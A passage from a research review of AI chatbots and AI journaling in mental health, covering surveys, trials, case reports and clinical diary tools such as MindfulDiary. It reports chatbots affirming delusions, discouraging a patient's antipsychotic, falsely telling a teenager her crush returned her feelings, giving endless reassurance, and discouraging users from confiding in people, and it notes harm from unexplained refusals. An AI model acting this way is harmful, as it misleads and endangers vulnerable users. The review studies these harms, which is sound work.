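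What people use AI for also seems to matter more than how often they use it. *Beyond Frequency* (2026), a survey of Chinese university students, found almost no link between overall use and depressive symptoms (β = −0.016). Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (β = 0.039), while those who used it to search for information had fewer (β = −0.089).

The link between companionship use and symptoms may not mean that emotional conversations are the problem. Students who used AI for programming (β = 0.057) or help with writing (β = 0.060) also had more symptoms, and those links were slightly stronger. It seems unlikely that asking AI to fix a computer program makes students depressed. Stress about coursework could explain the links with programming and writing, and some other difficulty, such as loneliness, could explain the one with companionship.

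None of this rules out a harmful effect of AI. A person might start using a chatbot because they feel low and then feel worse because of how it replies. To separate the effect of mood on use from the effect of use on mood, researchers could randomly encourage some heavy users to cut down and compare their mood with that of people who carried on as usual. Perlis and colleagues suggest this approach. Researchers have already used it with social media and found that giving it up for a while improved people's mood only slightly.

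### Who got worse?

The main results of these studies are averages or correlations across whole groups, so they don't show how many people got worse. Estimating how many got worse because of AI use would also require a comparison group, because some people's mood would worsen over eight weeks anyway.

Suppose 5% of people would become much more anxious over eight weeks without a journaling app, and 10% would with one. In a trial with about 127 people in each group, roughly the size of the Mirror trial if its groups were equal, about six people in the control group and 13 in the app group would become much more anxious. That difference would not be statistically significant, even though the app had doubled the risk. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

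In their final survey, Chandra and colleagues asked participants directly whether using AI had made their mental health problems worse. Such answers can reveal harms that don't show up in an average, but people may not know why they feel worse, and those who dropped out of the study don't answer.

The people most likely to get worse were often missing from these studies. The Mirror trial admitted only people with mild to moderate symptoms, although its registry entry lists no exclusions. Fan and Liu excluded people with suicidal thoughts from their experiment, which is a reasonable precaution, but general chatbots do not screen their users this way. Average results from these studies may therefore understate the risk for people who use chatbots most when they are in crisis.

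Only Fakouri and colleagues reported results for rumination, and no study reported results for pessimism. The closest measure of pessimism was the PHQ-9, which includes a question about feeling "down, depressed, or hopeless" over the past two weeks, but it mainly measures recent distress. If nightly AI summaries had made a diary user pessimistic, these studies probably would not have detected it.

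## Which users are most at risk, and why?

Few trials of AI journaling have included people with serious mental health problems, so most of the evidence about them comes from clinics and users' own accounts. This evidence suggests that a diagnosis alone is a poor predictor of risk, which also depends on how the system's behavior affects the person's particular difficulty. For example, a chatbot that answers the same question 20 times could help someone with a poor memory but harm someone who can't stop asking whether a mole is cancer.

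*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper on AI health advice, cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after looking up their symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved.

Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, found similar contrasts among chatbot users. They surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems who had had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. They analysed 290 such experiences, 70% with ChatGPT. About half had interfered with daily activities. The survey can't show how common such experiences are, because the researchers recruited only people who had had one. The chatbots also date from 2024 or earlier.

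The researchers merged some of these accounts into short fictional stories. In two of them, a chatbot gives harmful advice to someone who is already upset. John, who is restless but coping, trusts the chatbot less afterward. Leah, who struggles with her body image, reads that she should "regain discipline" and suffers physical harm.

The table lists six matches that worry clinicians and researchers. None of its evidence comes from a trial in which people with these difficulties used an AI system.

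| The user's difficulty | What the system might do | Best evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brooding in depression | Keep exploring causes | Experiments without AI; user reports |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder or health anxiety | Reassure without limit | User reports; one case report about general anxiety |
| Psychosis or mania | Agree uncritically | Case reports; hospital records |
| Trauma | Bring back memories without support | A few user reports |
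| Adolescence | Offer a ready-made description of the user | One case report; expert argument |
| Suicidal thoughts | Become the only one the user tells | User reports |

### Who turns to AI for support

People who seek emotional or mental health support from AI tend to be more distressed than those who don't. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of young adults in which using AI for social and emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning and exploration was associated with less. As with the earlier surveys, this doesn't show that AI caused the symptoms, but it does mean developers shouldn't assume that the typical person confiding in a chatbot is well.

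The largest collection of users' accounts comes from Reddit. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) used keywords and a language model to search 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities, and found 5,126 about using AI for therapy or emotional support. In about 70% of these, people described their own experience, and in the rest they asked for advice or for other people's experiences. Two language models then labelled each post by the writer's attitude to AI, the benefits and risks they mentioned, and their reason for using it.

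More posts were positive about AI (1,782) than negative (1,120), although the largest group was neutral. About half mentioned a risk or limitation. Dependence was the most common (14.1%), followed by worsening symptoms (11.7%), which included rumination, stronger anxiety and reactions to trauma.

Reddit posts about "self exploration", the category closest to self-reflection with AI, were more often positive than posts about seeking reassurance or companionship. This counts against the idea that self-reflection with AI usually goes badly. However, people who post about AI on Reddit may have had unusually good or bad experiences, and the models' labels for the posts often differed from those of the human coders who checked them.

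*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed two groups of users, who described similar benefits. They used chatbots to ease acute distress and to think more deeply about their behaviour and inner experiences. Some vented to a chatbot or exchanged ideas with it.

### Brooding in depression

A person who broods already spends a lot of time asking what is wrong with them, and an AI system can always suggest another answer. Suppose a depressed user asks why they feel so flat. The system suggests perfectionism, then a critical parent, then fear of rejection. Each explanation sounds plausible, but the user can't check any of them, so they have no obvious reason to stop looking.

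There is good evidence that brooding itself is harmful, and Watkins's experiments suggest that analysing causes is part of what makes it harmful. According to *Lost in Speech*, a paper on rumination and inner speech, brooding also helps to prolong depression and to bring it back after recovery.

The evidence that AI systems make brooding worse is much weaker. Some Reddit users reported more rumination, but Aghakhani and Rezapour grouped these reports with other worsening symptoms. Nobody compared these users with similar people who wrote alone. In the small Iranian trial, students who used ChatGPT in structured sessions ruminated less afterwards.

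Depression can also cause practical difficulties that an AI system is better suited to help with. Someone who can't face a pile of unopened letters might benefit from help deciding which to open first. On Reddit, people who used AI for organising and other practical support were more often positive about it. The risk therefore seems to come from an open-ended search for causes, which a depressed person who uses AI only to plan the day may never begin.

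### Reassurance in OCD and health anxiety

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves obsessions, which are unwanted, distressing thoughts, and compulsions, which are repetitive behaviours meant to relieve the distress. One common compulsion is reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking for comfort or certainty. For example, a person who fears they hit a cyclist while driving home might describe the drive to a friend and ask, "Would I have noticed?" The friend says "of course", and the person feels relieved for an hour, but then the doubt returns and they ask again.

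Friends eventually get tired of giving reassurance or realise that it isn't helping, but a chatbot may keep giving it. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that a chatbot's reassurance could also be more tempting than a friend's. It comes immediately and sounds certain, and users can rephrase the question until the answer addresses their exact fear. The driver could add that it was raining and the radio was on, then ask again.

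People recover from such fears partly by tolerating the doubt long enough to discover that the disaster doesn't happen. An instant answer could prevent this. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether AI reassurance has this effect, so their account is expert opinion. They also argue that hours of use are a poor measure of risk, because a user could spend the same hour drafting emails or asking about the cyclist.

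Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, looked for compulsive use of AI in 100 posts about AI from a Reddit community for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI as part of a compulsion. They asked it for reassurance, confessed to it or had it make decisions for them. One person joked that their friends probably thought they were better, since they now took their worries to ChatGPT instead. If this is common, family and friends could think someone has recovered when that person has only turned to AI.

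Other posts were more encouraging. One person said asking AI for reassurance always got them out of a spiral, and another's chatbot had stopped answering reassurance questions. Barkhuff, who has OCD, coded the posts alone and chose them from the top of Reddit's search results, so the study can't show how many people with OCD use AI this way.

Elias Aboujaoude, who runs Stanford's OCD clinic, told Crisis Now that it had become more evident over several months that general chatbots might be reinforcing patients' reassurance seeking and perfectionism.

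The most detailed account involves generalised anxiety, a condition of persistent worry, rather than OCD. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s who also had depression. She began using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024 because her boss recommended it. Over two years she came to ask it whether a new partner was losing interest, whether her ex-boyfriend would come back and how likely graduate schools were to accept her. She kept asking about the applications even though its predictions made her more distressed.

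Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers. She then asked, "Are you just saying that?", and her request for honesty became another way to seek reassurance. She felt more confident right after using ChatGPT but less confident in her own judgement over time. Hailey had doubted herself and sought reassurance from other people long before she used ChatGPT, and a single case can't show how much it added to these habits.

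Panic attacks raise a similar problem, because each one can feel like a medical emergency. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), an autoethnography, covers a researcher's own three years of using ChatGPT for panic attacks. A conversation could end while the symptoms or the search for help continued, so a developer who saw only the chat log might have assumed the answer had worked. One of the paper's aims for future systems is a stopping point for repeated checking.

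Opinion is divided on health anxiety. In *Journaling with large language models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) built a health diary with an AI system that comments on each entry, and they think such diaries might reduce health anxiety. But they evaluated theirs only by considering how seven invented people might use it. Reading that most headaches are harmless may well reassure a person who logs one, but someone with severe health anxiety may start worrying again and log another headache an hour later.

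People with health anxiety could make up a large share of a health app's users. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* cites a study in which over half of symptom-checker app users had clinically relevant health anxiety. It also argues that overcautious answers can feed this anxiety, so replacing reassurance with warnings wouldn't solve the problem.

### Agreement in psychosis and mania

In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality. They may have a delusion, which is a false belief that persists despite evidence against it. In mania, people have extreme energy, sleep very little and may believe they have exceptional powers. "AI psychosis" is an informal name for cases in which chatbot use seems to trigger or worsen such symptoms. Someone with these symptoms needs others to question their beliefs, and a chatbot that agrees with each belief could strengthen it through the feedback loop described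 earlier.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, and slept about five hours over six nights. He spent much of that week talking to ChatGPT to make sense of his drug experience.

One patient gave his doctors a transcript of his exchanges with ChatGPT. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it suggested that checking in and wanting care were signs of strength, whereas mania usually involved a loss of insight. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, and he initially refused it, citing the chatbot's advice.

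ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and say they cannot determine how much the chatbot contributed, if at all. His refusal of medication is the clearest harm, because he himself linked it to the chatbot.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a US medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The true figure is probably higher, because the search could find only cases in which a clinician knew about the chatbot use and recorded it.

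Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI in ordinary ways, such as looking up recipes. People may be more vulnerable early on, when neither they nor their families recognise what is happening. Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask more about recent habits when they first meet a patient.

The researchers judged that chatbots had mostly amplified existing symptoms (18 cases) and had rarely triggered new ones in people who had been well (three cases). This fits the view in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) that early symptoms may drive people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes the symptoms worse. The paper also cites a review of Danish psychiatric notes that identified 38 patients with documented harm from chatbots, most often delusions,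 suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and self-harm.

### Unguided recall after trauma

A therapist who asks about a traumatic event can see when the patient is becoming overwhelmed and slow down or change the subject. A text-based system receives only what the user types, so if someone stops typing because they are reliving an assault, the app may wait, then send a notification the next evening asking whether they'd like to continue.

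The direct evidence on trauma is limited to a few user reports. One person in the survey by Chandra and colleagues said a chatbot had given examples so close to their own bad experiences that the old emotions came back. The user hadn't chosen to revisit those events, and a journaling prompt that draws on stored memory could cause the same surprise. Some of the Reddit posts about worsening symptoms also mentioned reactions to trauma.

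The greatest concern is for people who can't calm down after recalling a painful event and have nobody to call. The expressive writing trials showed that recalling such an event isn't harmful in itself, and it is unclear whether AI makes recall more dangerous than writing alone does. People with complex post-traumatic stress disorder, which can follow prolonged or repeated trauma, were among the most active in the Reddit data. Aghakhani and Rezapour found that venting and self-exploration appeared more often in these users' posts.

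### Adolescents and ready-made identities

Adolescents are still working out who they are, so they may have less experience to compare with an AI system's description of them. If an app tells a 45-year-old that she avoids conflict, she can probably recall several arguments she started. A 14-year-old who reads the same thing after writing three entries about a friend may begin to think of herself as someone who avoids conflict, and act accordingly. Even some university students using DiaryMate adopted the AI's wording for their feelings.

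Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports the extreme case of a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. It also falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. Her parents took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia and bizarre behaviour. By then she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians.

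Doctors diagnosed the girl with bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorder and had previously had suicidal thoughts. She had been lonely and bullied, and she later called the chatbot "a replacement friend". She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a virus, so the chatbot was one of many possible influences.

Evidence for the less dramatic risk that a teenager adopts an unhelpful label is mostly expert argument. Armstrong points out that Hailey could challenge her self-doubt because she remembered writing good essays without AI, and suggests that starting to use AI earlier might have done more damage. Someone who has used AI since age 12 would have no such memories.

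Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, a quarter of whom had used chatbots for mental health support. But studies of AI's effects on mood and anxiety have focused mainly on adults, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*.

### Suicidal thoughts that only a chatbot hears about

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may feel enough relief to put off telling anyone else. Then the people who could sit with them, remove a means of suicide or take them to hospital don't know that anything is wrong. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* examines why people confide in chatbots and what happens when they do.

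Researchers analysed 230 Reddit posts to decide what to ask, then surveyed 202 US adults who had used AI for emotional support in the past year. All the respondents had recent mental health problems, and about half had had suicidal thoughts during that year. About 75% said the conversations were often or very often helpful or relieving, and 3% said they were often or very often harmful.

People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more problems. They relied on AI more (*d* = 0.47) and had more harmful or destabilising experiences (*d* = 0.42). They had also more often seen a chatbot encourage or normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce an unfounded belief (*d* = 0.57).

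54% of participants had seen at least one of these three behaviours. The figure was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among people with them, and 19 out of 21 among those who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year. Seeing these behaviours had no clear link with how often people used AI for support. These results fit the idea of a match, because someone in crisis may raise subjects on which a chatbot's agreement is harmful. But the survey relied on people's memories and judgements of what chatbots had said, and distress could have affected both.

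The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%). Only 31% cited cost, and only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Many people therefore had someone they trusted but didn't want to burden or worry them. Experiments have shown that people underestimate how willing others are to help. A person who always confides in a chatbot would have fewer chances to find this out.

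Some participants avoided professionals for practical reasons. One feared that if they went into hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease.

The chatbot may also help some people stay alive. Of the 107 participants who considered staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges very important, 65 said that AI helped them do so often or almost every time. Participants whose chatbot more often helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to report delaying acting on an urge (*r* = 0.39). This evidence, like the evidence of harm, is correlational and based on users' own reports, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other.

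### Does calling people vulnerable shut them out?

Developers who respond to these risks by barring anyone who mentions a mental illness could take support away from people who have little else. In the same survey, AI was the only support for 16% of participants, and about 70% of them had suicidal thoughts in the past year. On Reddit, people who rated AI above therapy had typically struggled to get professional care.

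Refusals can also do harm. One person in the survey by Chandra and colleagues became more anxious when a chatbot refused to suggest ways to reduce anxiety without properly explaining why.

Barring people by diagnosis would also miss many of those at risk. Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of OCD cases in the United States go undiagnosed. And someone whose OCD is well controlled would lose a tool they use only for shopping lists.

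If vulnerability depends on the match between user and system, that suggests changing what the system does before excluding the user. Sheppard Pratt, a US psychiatric hospital, advises people with OCD to tell a chatbot about their condition and ask it not to give reassurance or certainty. They can still use it for other things, such as making a worksheet for their therapy exercises. But this approach relies on the user, and Hailey could talk her way around her own instructions.

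Some people still support exclusion, including some with lived experience of mental illness. Chandra and colleagues held workshops with seven people who had such experience, and one wanted models to discuss mental health only if they had been built specifically for it and studied for a long time. That would be safer for someone whose chatbot is encouraging a delusion. But unless a specialist system were available, it would be a serious loss for a person who can't afford therapy and has nobody else to talk to at night.

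A temporary restriction is easier to defend. The man in Shah and Morrin's report stopped using ChatGPT while he was in hospital, where staff could give him the support he had been looking for online. Someone who loses a chatbot and gets nothing in its place is in a very different position.

### How quickly vulnerability changes

A person can also become vulnerable within days. The man in Shah and Morrin's report had no psychiatric history and was in an emergency department about a week after his symptoms began. Hailey used ChatGPT several times a day during a breakup or while waiting to hear from graduate schools, but could go days without it when life was calmer. A questionnaire that an app gives only at sign-up would miss such changes.

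Asking users how they are before each session would catch some of those at risk. It probably wouldn't have caught one man with mania, who wrote after recovering that he had believed he "was thinking more clearly than ever". His partner and a friend noticed that something was wrong and went with him to the hospital.

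## What changes when patients use AI journaling during treatment?

People in treatment have a clinician who might notice when they are getting worse. But many appointments are short and weeks apart, so a diary could show the clinician what happens in between.

AI journaling also has more serious consequences during treatment. Patients tend to have more severe symptoms than the volunteers in most trials of AI journaling. Their entries can influence their care, for example if a psychiatrist reads about a side effect and changes a prescription. Patients may also assume that a clinician is reading their entries. Someone who writes "I can't keep this up" in an app that their psychiatrist recommended may feel that they have asked for help, even if nobody will open the entry for three weeks.

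Patients can also overestimate their legal privacy protections. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites research in which many users believed that rules such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered their conversations with chatbots. Those rules don't apply to most chatbot platforms.

### MindfulDiary

*MindfulDiary* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of AI journaling in psychiatric care, tested a diary app on outpatients with major depressive disorder at a South Korean university hospital. The app ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models may behave differently.

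Thirty-six patients started and 28 completed the four weeks. The other eight lacked time or lost interest. Those who finished were 12 to 28 years old, with an average age of 17.6, and half had severe depressive symptoms. Psychiatrists had excluded anyone with specific intentions to harm themselves or a history of psychosis or substance-related disorders.

Kim and colleagues divided each conversation into states and wrote separate instructions for each one, because models often overlook parts of long instructions. After each patient message, GPT-4 summarised the conversation and decided whether to change state. It then wrote a reply using the instructions for the current state, the summary and the most recent messages.

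| State | What the model did | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport building | Chatted about the day and shared bits of information to encourage openness | 30% |
| Exploration | Asked open questions about feelings and closed questions about details | 62% |
| Wrap-up | Checked whether the patient had anything left to say | 1% |
| Sensitive topic | Responded to subjects such as self-harm and suicide | 6% |

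After three exchanges, the app turned the conversation into a diary entry, which patients could edit. They could then carry on talking or press a button to finish.

Only 62 of the 4,410 messages belonged to the wrap-up state, so most of the 501 entries must have ended without it. Sessions still lasted only about seven minutes on average, so the patients seem to have stopped on their own. Someone brooding late at night might find that harder.

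### When a patient mentioned self-harm

The app checked for risk before patients could write. Each session began with a version of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which includes a question about thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and a further question about recent attempts. If the answers suggested a risk, the app offered material for reducing stress and anxiety instead of the diary, and sent psychiatrists an alert.

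If the subject first came up during a conversation, the app notified psychiatrists, who could watch the exchange and step in. Meanwhile, the model acknowledged the patient's struggle, offered reassurance and gently asked how serious the thoughts were. If the patient described intense thoughts or a specific plan, the model urged them to go to a hospital or call a helpline.

Researchers watched every conversation live during each patient's first week and reviewed later ones within 12 hours. One 19-year-old woman with severe symptoms repeatedly mentioned suicide and self-harm. An expert contacted her, and the team suspended her use of the app for three days while the clinic reassessed her. She then resumed using it and had conversations with it on 24 of the 28 days overall.

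Her case suggests that close supervision can catch a patient in danger, but few clinics could have someone read every diary within 12 hours. Being turned away from the diary on a bad day might also upset some patients. Kim and colleagues did not report how often patients were turned away or how they felt about it.

### What the psychiatrists saw

For ordinary care, the five psychiatrists used a dashboard on the morning of a patient's appointment. They spent 5 to 10 minutes on each patient, so 20 patients would take 100 to 200 minutes. They usually checked the trend in PHQ-9 scores first and then read AI summaries of events and emotions. If anything had risen or fallen sharply, they opened the conversations.

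Looking for sudden changes in mood scores is a sensible way for a psychiatrist to save time, but it could miss patients whose mood stays low. In the Mirror journaling data, high-risk entries tended to follow long spells of low mood rather than sharp swings. A patient with the same poor score every night for three weeks would show no sudden change.

The psychiatrists said the diaries helped them understand their patients. One was pleased to find many positive entries, because patients rarely come to appointments to say they have been doing well. Diaries can give too bleak a picture when people write only after bad days, but this app also asked about ordinary days. One patient described their father praising a cake they had made.

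Another psychiatrist thought the app could ask questions that would be awkward coming from a clinician. If a patient speaks bitterly about their mother, a clinician who asks whether she was ever kind may seem to be taking her side. The psychiatrist thought patients would be less likely to suspect the app of this.

One of the psychiatrists' fears was that some patients, particularly those with borderline personality disorder, might exaggerate their distress in the diary to influence clinicians or parents. Kim and colleagues observed no exaggeration. One patient did ask their psychiatrist, "Have you seen what I wrote?", but the patient may simply have found some things easier to write than to say. A clinician who expects exaggeration might dismiss a genuine request for help.

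Another fear was that people with delusions would reread old entries and become surer of their beliefs, especially if the AI summary emphasised those beliefs. The study had excluded patients with psychotic disorders, so it could not test this. The paper reports no fears from the patients, who mostly described the app as engaging and helpful. But the team that built the app also conducted the interviews, which may have discouraged criticism.

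### Did the questions encourage rumination?

Kim and colleagues surveyed patients on depression, anxiety and coping three times but did not publish the results in this paper. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the app made patients better or worse. The conversations contain some hints of both.

In one published extract, a patient said that she felt pathetic and wanted to know why she was acting as she did. The app asked whether this happened often, why it was getting worse, where her stress came from, which problem was most pressing and what worried her most about it. By the end, she was describing how people talked behind her back and left her out, and how lonely this made her.

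The paper presents this exchange as an example of detailed reflection. The exchange also resembles the abstract self-questioning that Watkins found harmful, because each answer led to another problem and never to anything she could do. The extract leaves out the end of the conversation, so things may have improved.

Another patient said dancing didn't give her enough exercise, and she would like to try Pilates but had nowhere to do it. The app suggested following videos at home, which she said she hadn't thought of and could try the next day. A third patient said that when he wrote down his emotions alone, they were sometimes all he could think about, and he liked the app asking about other topics.

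Clinicians and patients may need different things from a diary. Before the team built the app, a psychiatrist told them it would be useful for a diary to explore questions such as "Why do I feel scared?" The answers could help a psychiatrist understand a patient's fear. But a patient who answers alone at night has to cope with any distress the question causes until the next appointment, whereas in the consulting room the psychiatrist could help immediately.

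### From full entries to summaries

Several newer projects condense patients' records for clinicians. *MIND* (2026) describes a dashboard that uses a language model to combine clinical notes, patients' own reports, and data from phones and wearable devices into a written account with charts. Sixteen clinicians who tested it rated it better than existing methods for finding relevant information and supporting decisions. The test did not measure whether patients' care improved.

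Diaries could also become a form of assessment. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had 108 people record an audio diary of about a minute every day for two weeks. Six language models then scored the recordings for a wide range of psychiatric symptoms. If clinics adopt this, patients may wonder what score an entry will get and change what they write.

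In *Relational Mediators* (2025), a study of how chatbots could support psychotherapy, clients wanted to control what they disclosed and when. One participant said that sharing information at their own pace would help them feel safer opening up.

Grow Therapy, a US mental health provider, offers patients journaling prompts and uses AI to condense what they write into a short list of themes. Patients can edit or delete the list and choose whether to share it with their therapist before the next session, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Grow Therapy rolls out AI-powered journaling to support engagement between sessions*. Shared entries do not automatically go into the medical record.

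The AI has a smaller role than in MindfulDiary, as it summarises the entry without asking a series of follow-up questions. Grow also reminds patients to write before their sessions, when they can soon discuss whatever comes up. The feature had been available for only a few weeks when Fierce Healthcare reported on it. The company said patients seemed eager to share, but it had no results on their symptoms.

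### What clinicians think

Many clinicians worry that such tools encourage patients to focus on themselves too much. *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives and/or experiences of digital mental health tools* (Martin, Eisner and Wittkowski, 2026) reviewed 15 qualitative studies with 604 participants in ten countries. Professionals widely agreed that these tools should support but never replace face-to-face care. They liked the idea of seeing symptoms as they happened, but worried about their workload and their responsibility for warnings they might see too late.

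Some professionals also feared that the tools would lead patients to "unhelpfully dwell on experiences". Martin and colleagues interpret this as a risk that too much self-reflection could reinforce rumination, particularly when people track their mood. Others feared that patients might mistake normal changes in mood for signs of a relapse.

These are opinions about what could happen, and none of the 15 studies in the review measured whether patients ruminated more. The phrase comes from *Use of the Internet and Mobile Phones for Self-Management* (Berry, Bucci and Lobban, 2017), a study based on focus groups with 20 mental health staff in the UK. The discussions were about the internet and mobile phones in general, five years before ChatGPT came out. Only four of the 15 studies covered specific tools that clinical services were already using, so many participants may have been imagining the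 effects.

Clinicians' experience still has some value as evidence because they may notice problems that trials miss, though they can also be mistaken. Many clinicians in the review expected older patients to struggle with digital tools, but some studies have found that older people engage with online programmes better than younger people do.

More recent surveys asked about AI directly. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll in which 88% of 197 practitioners were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight. In a survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 36% of psychologists said patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, according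 to APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*.

The APA figures are shares of psychologists, so they don't show that 36% of patients became dependent. A psychologist with one such patient among 50 could count towards the 36%. Only about 6% of the invited psychologists completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

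*Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from 354 clinicians in 25 countries. Among possible patient uses of AI, the clinicians found support between sessions the easiest to defend. Some described harm they believed they had seen, including a hospital admission that one clinician blamed partly on a patient's reliance on AI. Blease and colleagues consider the concerns about vulnerable patients credible, but say researchers need to study the harm instead of assuming it.

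Therapists may worry less when they know how a client uses AI. Those interviewed for *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* generally approved of clients using tools such as ChatGPT for journaling and other homework during therapy. They could discuss the results with the client and correct bad advice, but only if the client told them about it.

### Asking patients about AI

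Sentio, a US organisation that trains therapists, found that most patients don't mention their AI use unless asked. Some feel ashamed, but more often they don't realise it is relevant. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) describes a European survey in which many clients had not told their therapist.

APA's *Discussing AI use in therapy* advises clinicians to ask patients about their AI use. Its advice draws on a *JAMA Psychiatry* paper by Saba and Weeks, and Sentio summarises the main steps. Clinicians should ask about AI at the first appointment and mention that many people use it, so that patients don't feel judged. They should also ask what the patient uses it for and how it has helped, since someone may use the same chatbot as a diary, a confidant or a relationship coach.

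With the patient's permission, the clinician can ask, "Have any responses been less helpful or made you feel worse?" Patients can also bring conversations to their sessions, and clinicians can suggest prompts that challenge unhelpful thoughts. Saba told Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026) that people regularly ask chatbots about stress and relationships, so these conversations could be a "treasure trove of information".

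According to the Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA), many clinicians don't ask basic questions about how much patients use AI and in what pattern. Asking whether a chatbot feels supportive may not reveal rumination, because a patient who broods with it every night could truthfully say yes. To spot rumination, a clinician could ask when the patient uses it, whether they keep returning to the same topic and how they feel afterwards. The answers could show, for example, that a patient asks the same question about their marriage at one every morning and sleeps badly afterwards.

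No study has tested whether asking patients about their AI use improves their health. Asking takes only a few minutes, though, and could reveal problems such as a chatbot discouraging someone from taking their medication.

### Who reads the diary?

A clinician may read a patient's entries, see only summaries or see nothing. No trial has compared these arrangements, so the table combines evidence from the studies above with inference.

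| | Reads entries | Sees summaries | Sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might notice deterioration | The clinician | The clinician, if the summary includes it | The patient, family or friends |
| How quickly | Within hours with constant review, otherwise at the next appointment | Usually at the next appointment | When the patient mentions it or someone asks |
| What the patient may hold back | Anything they don't want the clinician to know | Themes they delete or choose not to share | Possibly little from the diary, but a lot from the clinician |
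| What the clinician may miss | Tone of voice, appearance and anything unwritten | Exact wording, repetition and one-off remarks | Everything the patient doesn't bring up |

A clinician who reads full entries is most likely to notice a change, but only after opening the diary. If a patient starts to get worse two days after a monthly appointment, a psychiatrist who reads the diary on the morning of the next appointment won't find out for almost four weeks. The MindfulDiary team responded sooner because it had live alerts and people to review conversations, which most clinics would struggle to staff.

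Patients may also censor what they write. Someone who has stopped taking antidepressants might leave this out to avoid an argument, and someone who fears being sent to hospital might not mention suicidal thoughts. However, Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disclosed a lot to a chatbot whether or not they intended to share it with a health professional. Some patients may even write more openly because they want the clinician to know something they can't say aloud.

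Summaries of journal entries take less time to read and let patients keep some things private, but an accurate summary can still mislead the therapist by leaving out something important. Suppose a patient writes five entries in a week. Four are about a manager who criticizes them, and the fifth mentions that they stopped taking their medication. A list of themes might read "conflict at work, poor sleep, low confidence". The patient approves the list because all of it is true, and the therapist spends the session on the manager without knowing about the medication.

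Summaries of journal entries could be particularly bad at showing rumination, because they remove repetition. If a patient asked "What's wrong with me?" in four entries about their manager, a summary may reduce this to "low confidence", and a therapist who read only the summary wouldn't see that the question was repeated. Summaries also don't cover days when the patient wrote nothing, and some people with depression stop recording their mood when they feel low. MindfulDiary's dashboard partly avoided this problem by showing when patients wrote and how much.

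The AI may also change a patient's meaning when it writes the entry. In the conversation about the cake, the patient said that their father's praise made them feel they had done something great. The AI wrote that they felt "like I am an amazing person". The patient may have used those words in a part of the conversation that the paper leaves out, but a psychiatrist who read only the generated entry couldn't tell whose words they were. A psychiatrist looking for signs of mania might then mistake happiness about a cake for unusually high self-regard.

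When the clinician can't see the AI journal, patients can write freely, including about the clinician. This suits patients who want a private place to think and can ask for help, but it is riskier for those who tell only the journal how bad things have become. Because the clinician has to rely on what the patient says in appointments, it helps to ask about AI use regularly, not just at the first visit.

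Patients need to know when, if ever, their clinician will read their journal entries. A psychiatrist who recommends a diary app could explain that they will read the entries only on the morning of each appointment, and tell the patient whom to call if they need help sooner. A patient who knows this is less likely to write a plea for help at night and wait for the psychiatrist to reply.

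## Can the conversation be designed to avoid feeding rumination?

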